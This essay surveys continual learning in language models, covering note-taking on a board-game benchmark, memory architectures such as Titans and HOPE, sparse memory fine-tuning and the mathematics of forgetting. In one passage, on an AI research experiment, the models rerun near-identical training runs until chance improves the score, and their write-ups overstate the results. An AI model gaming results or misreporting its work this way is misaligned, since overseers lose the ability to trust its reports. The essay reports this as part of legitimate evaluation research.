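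The argument is sound within its limits, but the pipeline has only a few stages, and developers take precautions between them, such as mixing in old data or penalising the model for drifting from its earlier outputs. We cannot infer from its success what would happen over thousands of small updates from one person's work.

Lampinen sees cumulative learning as the remaining gap. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models do not reliably get the same benefit from the related material they have seen. They often learn a new task well in context, but there is no general method for keeping that knowledge afterwards.

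He lists several partial remedies. A model can write out the implications of what it has read and then train on them. It can retrieve documents, keep notes, or store a compressed version of its key-value cache. Developers can also train a model to answer without a context as it would have answered with it, which moves what it learned from that context into its weights. None of these methods scales without limit, since a context window cannot hold every document and nobody can train a model on every conversation.

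Lampinen leaves open whether a combination of these methods would be enough or whether the division between context and weights must be removed. He suggests that the expense and difficulty of updating weights frequently, or separately for each user, often hold such combinations back. These obstacles should shrink as smaller models come to match the performance of today's large ones.

### Can notes pass on a skill?

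Patel thinks written notes cannot replace practice. In a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he imagines a beginner who tries to play a saxophone, plays badly and writes down what went wrong. The student then hands the notes to another beginner, who does the same. Nobody learns to play, no matter how many students take a turn or how good the notes become.

The best reply is that a language model already has a great many general skills from pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the notes only have to add what is particular to one job. Similarly, a good clarinettist could learn a lot from a page of notes on the saxophone, because the notes would only have to cover the differences. Unlike a saxophonist, a model that works out a difficult procedure can also save it as a program, which the next copy can run without any practice. The reply fails where a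 task needs a skill that the model lacks and cannot put into code.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested something close to this in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, published in July 2026. In the game, Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness mainly by playing cards. Few people know the game, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The models played the same opening section 10 or 30 times, took notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their attempts would count.

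GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not improve at the game, even over 30 attempts. Mistakes cause "fatigue", which uses up the player's cards and shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, a player who moves at random takes 3.5, and the two models took 2.1. The models also tried few different decks, although they could use most of their attempts to experiment.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. This closely resembles Patel's example, except that an expert wrote the notes instead of a beginner. The models completed 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, while the expert had completed 20. Poor note-taking was therefore only part of the problem, because the models also struggled to apply good advice. A later guide with explicit steps helped more.

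The picture changed within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the page that tracks the test, defines a learning score:

learning score = best result after practice − best result without practice

Each result is the better of two scored playthroughs, with the model having either eight earlier playthroughs to learn from or none. In July, the learning scores were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. More recently, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

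This is the best evidence so far that notes can partly replace weight updates. The weights stayed fixed during each run, and notes were the only reliable way to keep specific information once the software had summarised the older context. The difference between July and the autumn was that developers had trained new models, which were better at learning from notes.

One reason for caution is that extra practice added little when Epoch AI allowed 18 playthroughs instead of 10, whereas a lifelong learner would ideally keep improving. An outside audit in July also found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The comparison with people is rough, because only 13 people completed the study and Epoch AI measured their learning as the gain from a player's first two attempts to the final two, which may exaggerate it.

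The same test complicates the case for longer contexts. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software summarised its context at 250,000 tokens than when the software waited until the window was nearly full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier summary. A longer context therefore helps only a model that can use it. That is consistent with Amodei's view that long contexts are a matter of training, but most of the models in the test could not yet use them well.

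Evidence from other games is mixed. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, summarises a study by Yingying Guo and colleagues in which 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Most students shifted from taking the largest immediate gain to planning ahead. Measures of behaviour improved for 11 of 12 players in one game, 10 of 11 in another and 8 of 9 in the third. Four kinds of AI agent designed to improve themselves made only brief, intermittent progress. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents reflected on their games but could not turn those reflections into reusable changes in behaviour, which is almost exactly Patel's complaint.

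Dent (2026) reports in *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* that four agents beat the game in October without human help, by sharing tips and mistakes and warning each other about threats. But the internet is full of advice about Minecraft, so these agents were not complete beginners.

### The forecast for 2026

Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the forecast looks half right at best. Patel wrote during the year that no model had yet learned different things for different users by updating its weights. Models that do learn after release, such as Cursor's, learn the same things for all users. Cursor's code-completion system predicts which suggestions programmers will accept, and it has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from.

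Douglas's case is stronger if notes and context count as learning, because scores on Earthborne Rangers rose quickly. But one board game is narrow evidence that the problem is solved. Amodei was more careful. In February he told Patel there was "a good chance" that a single model would learn on the job within a year or two, so his forecast runs until early 2028. He also thought most of the economic effects would come without it.

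### Whether general intelligence requires it

Whether present methods are enough depends on how one defines general intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors (2025) define it by comparison with human abilities. *Continual Learning*, an essay about their paper, explains that they start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a map of human cognitive abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. Long-term memory storage is a separate ability on this map, and the AI models of 2025 scored effectively zero on it. The essay treats long contexts and retrieval as workarounds that give only an illusion of memory. Its example is a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

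How much a zero matters depends on how one combines the scores. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on a tenth. The ordinary average is 90%, which looks close to general intelligence. The essay mentions an objection by Fourati (2025), who prefers a measure built on the generalised mean

M = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

where the x terms are the scores and p sets how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. With p at 1, this is the ordinary average. With p at 0.5, the same system scores 81%, and as p approaches zero, so does the score. Fourati combines the results for a range of values of p. The choice between these measures is really a judgement about whether a mind without long-term memory is nearly complete or badly broken, and the mathematics can't make that judgement.

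Storing memories is also not enough for continual learning. *Continual Learning* points out that a system might record everything that happens to it and still not get better at anything. The essay adds that nobody can forecast when general intelligence will arrive if it requires an ability on which there is no measurable progress. That was a fair point in 2025, but the results on Earthborne Rangers now provide something to measure, if one accepts notes as a form of memory.

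Others judge a system by the work it can do. Lambert wrote in 2025 that "what we have today is a form of AGI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks language models would have "a transformational impact" even if they stayed near current levels and never gained continual learning. But people who judge systems by their work also disagree. In February 2026 Amodei said he did not believe AI was basically at AGI, and that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed.

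Epoch AI has tried to measure useful work directly by giving models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Earlier in the year, their colleague Anson Ho had found that AI failed every task he gave it from his own job. These tests scored individual tasks, so they don't measure whether a model would become more useful over six months in the job, which is what Patel wants from an employee.

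A definition of general intelligence based on human abilities includes long-term memory. If the standard is instead the work a model can do, continual learning is necessary only if some important jobs require it. Lampinen doubts that it is clearly necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but the model may still discover something new there.

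### What fixed-weight models did in 2026

The most striking example came from mathematics. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed it.

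No report suggests that Anthropic updated Claude's weights during the work. If it did not, a model that had stopped learning in this sense contributed to one of the most famous results in mathematics. This is very strong evidence of ability, but much weaker evidence about learning. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since his student days, and he could keep learning throughout. The Lean code may also have helped by serving as a written memory that few jobs offer, more reliable than ordinary notes because Lean checks each step and later steps can build on proved ones.

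An Epoch AI experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) had a less favorable result. It tested whether models can invent a new training method. Human researchers had recently published a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave two models with no prior exposure to the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors (the chips that train neural networks). The models had no internet access and were told to devise a method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the improvement with that of the human method.

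On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

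The agents changed the weights of the models they were experimenting on, but not their own. They could keep what they learned from thousands of dollars' worth of experiments only in their contexts and files, and it did not lead them to a good method. This does not show that fixed weights caused the failure, because most human researchers would also fail to invent a given successful technique on demand, and the test used only one paper.

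The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were probably trained on the paper, so retraining had already taught them the idea. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments. Both still fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper, so having the method in the weights or in the context was not enough to reproduce that result.

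Retraining sometimes also gives a model the skill. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) tested models on a difficult card game that leading models could barely beat a few months earlier. The newest models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Someone using an older model would have seen no such progress until the next release, however many games the model played.

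## The case for a new architecture, and what new architectures have shown

Some researchers think models depend on retraining because their design has no part that can learn quickly without damaging the rest. They want to add such a part, an idea they take from the brain.

### A fast memory and a slow one

In 1995 the psychologist James McClelland and two colleagues argued that mammals need two kinds of memory, because a single network cannot learn quickly without risking the loss of what it already knows. Transformer summarizes their theory, known as complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap very little. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, changes its connections slowly, more like an artificial neural network.

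Fast learning is risky when memories share connections, because a large change made to store one memory disturbs the others, as happened to the network that learned the ones and then the twos. Storing all memories separately prevents this but makes it hard to find what they have in common. A slow learner can find this if it trains on many examples mixed together. According to the theory, the hippocampus therefore replays recent experiences so that the neocortex can absorb them gradually, mixed with older ones. Shuffling the training data mixes the examples for an artificial network in a similar way.

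*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. The comparison is a good one, but it does not show that we need a new architecture. A transformer already has a kind of fast memory, since it can use a new fact as soon as the fact enters the context. It lacks a way to move that fact into its slow memory, the weights. A new kind of layer could do this, but so could an ordinary training job that runs every night on the day's conversations. The evidence from the brain does not favour either option.

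Using two memories also creates a problem, because a stored memory works like a pointer to features represented elsewhere in the network. If later learning changes those features, the pointer leads to the wrong place. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), an essay from a company that runs AI models for other firms, takes this point from the researcher Beren Millidge. The essay suggests that the brain largely fixes its shared features after childhood and learns everything else in terms of them, which means the fixed part can never improve.

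### Titans: a memory that trains while the model runs

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) gives a language model a second memory alongside attention, the operation by which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. Attention is precise, but the computation it requires grows steeply with the length of the text, so Titans limits it to a short stretch. The second memory is a small neural network that learns by updating its weights as the model processes the text.

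For each token, the model computes a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. The key works like the label on a file and the value like the file's contents. Given the key k, the memory network M should return the value v, and its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

After each token, the memory's weights change in two steps:

S ← βS − η∇ℓ

M ← (1 − α)M + S

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the memory recalls the value poorly, and the researchers treat it as a measure of surprise. The step size is η, as in ordinary gradient descent. The momentum term S is a running total of recent gradient steps, and β sets how much of the old total carries over. The forgetting rate α shrinks the old weights slightly to make room for new information.

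Suppose the memory has a single weight and multiplies the key by it. As in the earlier example of gradient descent, the weight is 1, the key is 2 and the value is 6, so the squared error is 16 and its slope is −16. With η at 0.05, the gradient term adds 0.8. If S was 0.5 after the previous token and β is 0.6, S becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.1. With α at 0.1, the new weight is 0.9 × 1 + 1.1 = 2. Given the same key again, the memory returns 4, and the squared error falls from 16 to 4.

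Momentum keeps the weight changing on later tokens. Even if the memory recalls the next value perfectly, so that the gradient is zero, S is still 0.66 and the weight changes. The design includes momentum because important information often comes just after the surprising moment. The model computes α, β and η from each token, so it can drop the momentum when the subject changes, or wipe the memory by setting α close to 1. It learns how to compute them, and how to form keys and values, in ordinary training, and the weights that do this stay frozen when the model is in use.

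The largest Titans models had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. The two best versions averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, against about 49% for a comparable transformer and 51.4% for the best rival hybrid. The advantage was much clearer on long texts. In tests of finding one item hidden in 16,000 tokens, the version that passes its retrieved memories to attention succeeded 95–98% of the time, depending on the item. Mamba2, a well-known design with a simpler memory, never got above 6%.

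Behrouz and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the design one at a time. Removing either forgetting or momentum from the update rule raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 27.0 to about 29.0. Replacing the deep memory network with a single linear layer raised it to 28.5. For predicting text, the details of the update rule therefore mattered at least as much as the shape of the network it updates.

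Other researchers had trouble checking these claims. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the model, reports that the original came without code and left several design choices unclear.

A bigger limitation is that the memory does not last. *ATLAS* (2025), a later paper with the same lead author, says that typically nothing learned carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared, and for that reason uses the phrase "test time memorization" rather than "test time training." Titans is a better way to read one very long document, but it would still start from scratch with the next one.

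### Nested Learning and HOPE

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues describe a transformer as a network whose parts adapt at only two speeds. Attention responds to every new token, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. They propose adding parts that update at speeds in between.

Their design replaces a feedforward layer with a chain of blocks, each with its own schedule. A block with weights θ waits until C tokens have gone by and then takes all its steps at once:

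θ ← θ − Σ η∇L(θ)

The sum runs over those C tokens, and L is usually the next-token loss. Suppose three blocks have C set to 500, 2,000 and 8,000. Over 8,000 tokens, the fast block changes 16 times, the middle block four times and the slow block once. An ordinary transformer is the special case with one block that never changes.

When new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block is meant to still hold it. Training also sets the starting weights of all the blocks together, which makes it possible for the lost knowledge to return to the fast block. But this protection is partly a delay, because the slow block will also train on the new subject if it goes on for long enough.

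HOPE, the model built on this idea, puts a more elaborate version of the Titans memory in front of the chain. Titans uses fixed weights to produce the keys and values, while HOPE uses small networks that are still learning. These networks also produce the step size and the forgetting rate, so the model can adjust how it learns as well as what it has stored.

The researchers trained HOPE from scratch at two sizes and compared it with other designs on the same eight kinds of test:

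| Average score | 760 million weights, 30 billion tokens | 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| Titans | 51.7% | 56.8% |
| HOPE | 52.3% | 58.0% |

These results are good, but they measure general language ability and provide little evidence about learning over time. To test that, the researchers converted two existing Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, by giving their feedforward layers different speeds and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models then had to sort short texts into categories that arrived in stages. Two of the three datasets contained customer queries, with 150 and 77 categories, and the third contained encyclopedia entries on 70 topics.

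HOPE was the most accurate on all three datasets. The comparison methods included the same Llama model with the same extra training but unchanged layers, which relied on its context alone. They also included elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and InCA, which gives the model an external learner.

The translation test is more interesting because it directly tests whether a model can learn something new without losing what it learned just before. The models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, into English. The unconverted model did reasonably well when it studied each language separately, but when it studied one after the other, its scores fell to roughly what it could achieve from pretraining alone. HOPE with three extra levels of memory almost matched the unconverted model's scores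 from studying each language separately. Two languages are a short sequence, though.

HOPE is much weaker at exact recall. When it had to pick out the right line from many similar ones in 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.8%, against 61.4% for a transformer. A version that kept ordinary attention and changed only the feedforward layers scored 60.8%, so a practical system would probably need both attention and the modified layers. On BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long documents, HOPE still performed well at 10 million tokens, which is more text than the office worker in the earlier estimate would read and hear in six months. But it needed fine-tuning on the task first, and small models like this can perform much worse without it.

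Bing Liu's complaint that such a model merely forgets a little less is fair for the sorting tests. He also told the publication Transformer that the idea was not new, and that these systems still need people to give them neatly packaged data and decide which parts should change when. With several learning systems running in parallel, he said, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes." He thinks a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was facing.

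The article adds that Google did not test whether HOPE could pick up new skills in real-world settings. Google's tests did include a new skill, translating from Manchu, but the researchers chose the lessons and their order, which is what Liu objects to.

Chris Paxton, a roboticist, criticised HOPE's small scale. He compared its 760 million to 1.3 billion weights with the trillion or so that people attributed to Gemini 3 Pro, and called HOPE "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". His figures leave out the converted Llama models, but even 8 billion weights is less than 1% of a trillion. A replication at a hundred times the size would be the best answer to this criticism, but there is no well-known one yet. Even Ali Behrouz doubts that the design is enough for continual learning.

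Baseten's more technical doubt is that someone has to choose the number of speeds and the rate of each by hand, with no clear reason for any particular choice. Baseten admits it doesn't know the method well enough to be sure. The worry is still reasonable, because the right speeds presumably depend on how fast the world changes, which nobody knows in advance.

### Sparse memory layers

Another way to protect old knowledge is to change very few weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced one feedforward layer in the middle of a model with a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the model runs four parallel lookups, each selecting the 32 slots whose keys match best, and combines the values of the selected slots.

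It would be natural to train whichever slots the new data use, but this still causes a good deal of forgetting. Some slots help with grammar or general knowledge, and nearly every text uses them. The researchers therefore borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (slot's share of lookups in this batch) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary pretraining text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose one slot receives 2% of the lookups for a new fact but also appears in 900 of the background batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1001/901), or about 0.002. Another slot receives only 0.5% of the lookups but appears in nine background batches, so it scores about 0.023, roughly eleven times as much. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the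 main experiment, and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, using 64 paraphrases of each. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and by 71% after training with adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that are trained while the original ones stay fixed. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. Sparse memory fine-tuning also had the advantage when the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia articles.

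These percentages overstate what the table of slots achieves, because sparse fine-tuning used plain gradient descent while the other methods used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The ranking still looks solid, because Lin and colleagues report that sparse fine-tuning also forgot less, by a smaller margin, when every method used AdamW. Plain gradient descent made full fine-tuning and adapters forget less, but they also learned less.

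The experiment also indicates where the model stores a fact. For a typical fact, all the paraphrases and the test question had 100 to 500 slots in common, but the model often needed to update far fewer to learn it. For example, it needed to update only 25 slots to learn that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna.

In a smaller-scale follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights. They replaced three of its feedforward layers with untrained tables of slots, then trained those tables until the model could write properly again. The model then learned new trivia faster than with full fine-tuning and lost less of its arithmetic ability. This suggests that developers can add such a memory without training a new model from scratch. But the paper doesn't compare the method with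 adapters, and it gives two different figures for the amount of retraining data, so it adds only a little to the case for a new architecture.

These tests covered only facts, which a search over stored documents already handles well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real aim is a model that gets better at work such as programming. A skill may be much harder to confine to a few slots. As Baseten points out, networks generalise because they reuse the same features in many situations, and a method that keeps new knowledge separate works against that reuse. The experiments measured how much the model forgot, but not whether learning one thing helped it learn the next.

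### Training on the text as it arrives

Titans belongs to a family of methods called test-time training, in which some of a model's weights change while it is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, end of 2025) reports one of the strongest results, using an almost ordinary transformer whose attention is limited to the most recent 8,000 tokens. To remember anything earlier, the model trains on the text it is reading. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on its own next-token predictions, changing only feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second feedforward layer that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

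Ordinary pretraining optimizes the weights to predict well as they stand, but this method depends on pretraining them to predict well after they have been updated on the text so far. That requires computing how a change to the starting weights would affect the result of later gradient steps, which means taking gradients of gradients.

In a small demonstration, the researchers removed attention completely, so that the model could see only the current token, and let it train on the text as it read. These updates barely helped after ordinary pretraining, but when pretraining took them into account, the model did almost as well as one with full attention. The two versions had the same architecture and update rule and differed only in their training objective, which fits Patel's view that the objective is the real bottleneck.

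The full-sized version had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. It made good use of contexts up to 128,000 tokens, with a slightly lower loss than a transformer with full attention, and at that length it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it loses details even when it keeps the gist. It found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

A lower loss on the rest of a document is also weak evidence that a model has learned something it can use later. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 24 papers on test-time training and related methods by what their evidence could support. It put the work of Tandon and colleagues in the lowest group, for adapting to the text at hand, and TTT-Discover, in which a model trains on its own scored attempts at a problem, in the middle group. To reach the top group, a study would have to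 show that a model told something once can use it after the original text is gone, without making its answers to unrelated questions worse.

They then showed that a model's loss on the right answers can fall without the model giving those answers. They taught made-up access codes to three ordinary Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion weights, using a single training step on an adapter. The loss on the right answers fell by about 0.5 to 0.7, but none of each model's 48 attempts to recall the codes was correct. A fall of 0.5 multiplies a token's probability by about 1.65, so a token that started at 1% would still be under 2%, and the model would nearly always produce a different one.

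A stronger update did make the smallest model recall 73% of the codes, but the share of unrelated answers it retained fell from 98% to 10%. Song and colleagues did not test HOPE or sparse memory layers, which are designed to avoid such damage. Still, the result is a good reason to discount any claim of lasting memory that relies on the loss alone.

### What "architecture alone" could mean

The four designs have more in common than their descriptions suggest:

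| Design | Weights that change in use | When they change | What protects the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | a small memory network | as the text arrives | the main network is frozen |
| HOPE | memory networks and feedforward blocks | each on its own schedule | slow blocks change rarely |
| Sparse memory layers | the few slots most specific to the new data | with each new batch | all other weights are frozen |
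| Tandon and colleagues' method | feedforward layers in the last quarter | every 1,000 tokens | extra frozen layers |

All the methods in the table learn by gradients. They change which weights move, when, and how far, but not the basic rule. HOPE departs furthest from that rule by adding a term that weakens whatever the memory currently returns for a key before writing the new value, but it still uses the gradient. If Sutton is right that following gradients is too slow for a lifetime of learning, his objection applies to all of them.

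Whether a new architecture alone could bring continual learning depends on what "architecture" means. If it means only the layout of the network, with training and release as they are now, the claim looks hopeless, because all the weights would still be frozen in use. If it includes a part that keeps changing, it also covers an update rule, an objective for that rule and a decision to unfreeze some weights. Behrouz and colleagues welcome this broader meaning, arguing that architectures and optimizers are the same kind of thing working at different speeds, in which case it makes little sense to ask what one could do without the other.

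The distinction between changing and frozen weights is not always clear. Tandon and colleagues point out that when the memory is a single linear layer, the gradient updates become those of known recurrent networks, whose changing values are usually called activations. Titans can therefore be described as a network that keeps training or as a frozen network with an unusually large working memory. Under the second description, it counts against Byrnes's argument that a frozen network can imitate only about as many learning steps as it has layers, because Titans takes real gradient steps for as long as the text continues. This doesn't show that such a small memory could learn a whole new subject, such as linear algebra, which is Byrnes's example.

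An experiment could show how much of the benefit comes from the layout. Researchers would pretrain an ordinary transformer and a network with the new layout on the same data, with equal numbers of weights. They would then train both on the same new tasks in the same order, with the same objective and optimizer, and let every weight change. After each task, they would clear the context and test both networks on the new task and all the old ones. If the network with the new layout forgets less for the same amount of learning, the improvement comes from the layout. A further run in which only selected weights can change would show what the selection adds.

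Plain gradient descent suited the sparse memory but not its rivals, so comparing two networks with the same optimizer could favour one of them. It would be better to run both with several optimizers and step sizes, and compare the best trade-off between learning and forgetting each can reach.

Parts of this experiment have already been done. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all of their model, including its table of slots, in the usual way, it forgot far more than it did with sparse updates. Its loss on a set of school mathematics problems ended at 3.87, compared with less than 1.5 with sparse updates. The step sizes were different, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the table clearly gave no protection by itself. Tandon and colleagues ran a similar check at 760 million weights. An ordinary transformer had a loss of 2.827, while their modified layout had a loss of 2.825 with updates turned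 off and 2.805 with them on. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from the updates, although this measures prediction within a text and not what the model keeps afterwards.

Ruiz-Garcia's adding network avoided forgetting through its layout alone, but only with the method of addition built in. In a more general network, the layout still determines which selective updates are possible. Goyal and colleagues explain that every weight in an ordinary feedforward layer helps process every token, so no small set of weights belongs to one fact. A table of slots creates such sets, which the training method can then update selectively.

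Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory, now treats architecture as one tool among several. She and Dan Biderman founded Engram, a company that trains models on the documents and conversations of individual teams. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she lists sparse architectures alongside adapters, which are small enough to train separately for each team. She says the company also has to work out how to turn a raw document or conversation into something a model can learn from. Biderman says their method works on any transformer whose weights they can access.

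## Does gradient descent make forgetting unavoidable?

Titans, HOPE and sparse memory layers all learn by gradient descent, so none of them could work for long if gradient descent made forgetting unavoidable. Sutton does not think it does, and in an interview with Sequoia Capital he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that still follows gradients. Whether or not his cure works, the arithmetic of a single training step shows where forgetting comes from.

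### The interference rule

Suppose a network has learned task A and now takes a gradient step on task B. The step changes the weights by −η∇L_B. For a small step, the change in A's loss is roughly the change in each weight times the slope of A's loss with respect to that weight, added up over all the weights:

ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot product multiplies the two tasks' slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on B also lowers the loss on A, which is transfer. If it is negative, the step on B raises the loss on A, which researchers call interference. If the gradients are at right angles, the dot product is zero and a small step on B barely changes the loss on A.

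Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, apply the same rule to language models, with single tokens in place of tasks. Computing all the gradients in a large model would take too long, so they derive an approximation that needs only the numbers from an ordinary forward pass. In one test, they used the approximation to rank school mathematics problems by how much each should help in training, then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the top 5%. Its accuracy reached 63.6%, compared with 61.0% after training on a random 5%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the rule is still useful in real language models.

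### Two tasks and two weights

A model with two weights shows how interference becomes forgetting. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which the model already does. Task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 0), for which it currently outputs 1.

Training it on B alone then raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because B's second input is 0 and w₂ has no effect on B's error. The weights (3, 1) solve B, but the output for A is now 4 instead of 2.

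At the start, A's error and gradient are both zero, so the interference rule predicts no damage from the first step. With squared error and η at 0.1, that step moves w₁ to 1.4 and raises A's error to 0.16. The prediction is wrong because the rule leaves out the curvature of the loss. At this new point, A's gradient is (0.8, 0.8), B's is (−3.2, 0), and their dot product is −2.56. For a second step with the same η, the rule predicts that A's error will rise by 0.256, but it rises by 0.358. If η is 0.01 for this second step, the predicted rise is 0.0256 and the actual rise is 0.0266, so the rule is accurate when steps are small.

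The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks, since 3 − 1 = 2. But B's loss doesn't depend on w₂, so gradient descent on B alone leaves w₂ unchanged.

Alternating between the tasks finds this solution. After training on B has moved the weights to (3, 1), training on A lowers both weights equally, to (2, 0). Another round on B gives (3, 0), and another on A gives (2.5, −0.5). After successive rounds on B, the output for A is 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, so the model forgets half as much each time, and the weights converge to (3, −1). The learning rule is the same, and only the order of the data has changed. Gradient descent therefore does not make forgetting unavoidable, but the learner needs some information about A while it learns B.

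It also requires that a joint solution exist. The only weights that solve both A and B are (3, −1), which give 5 for the input (2, 1). If a third task required an output of 0 for that input, any learning rule would leave at least one of the three tasks unsolved. Such conflicts are unusual in large networks, which can typically learn all the tasks if the training interleaves them.

### Replay, projection and weight penalties

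Replay supplies the missing information as data. If each step uses the sum of both gradients, A's loss changes by

ΔL_A ≈ −η(‖∇L_A‖² + ∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The squared term is never negative, and it grows as A's gradient grows. Replay therefore has little effect while the model still performs A well, and counteracts forgetting more strongly once the model starts to forget.

The difficulty is getting the old data. *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* points out that a language model's training data are vast and often not public, so someone who adapts the model cannot easily collect a sample that covers everything it can do. Developers can keep some of the much smaller post-training dataset, or have a model generate examples of the old material. A related method, distillation, penalises differences between the model's outputs and those of its earlier version.

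Projection preserves the model's outputs on A's inputs without needing the correct answers. In the two-weight model, any change at right angles to (1, 1) leaves A's output unchanged. Training on B pushes the weights in the direction (1, 0). Removing the part of that push along (1, 1) leaves (½, −½), so w₁ rises and w₂ falls by the same amount. The weights move in a straight line from (1, 1) to (3, −1), and the output for A stays at 2 throughout.

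Projection is the neatest of the remedies, but it leaves fewer directions for later learning. Once the model has learned both tasks, the protected inputs span both dimensions and projection reduces every further step to zero, so the model retains both tasks perfectly but can't learn anything else. A large network has far more directions available, but protection is less exact because the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others.

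Elastic weight consolidation instead stores an estimate of how much each weight matters. It adds a penalty to B's loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fₖ(wₖ − w̃ₖ)²

Here w̃ₖ is the value of weight k after task A, and λ sets the overall strength. The importance Fₖ is the average squared slope of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight, measured on task A. The two weights in the example matter equally for A. If each squared change counts as much as B's squared error (a penalty of strength 1), training minimises

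(w₁ − 3)² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²

and stops at (2, 1). The output is 3 for A and 2 for B, so the model is wrong by 1 on each. A stronger penalty would favour A and a weaker one would favour B, but the two errors always add up to 2.

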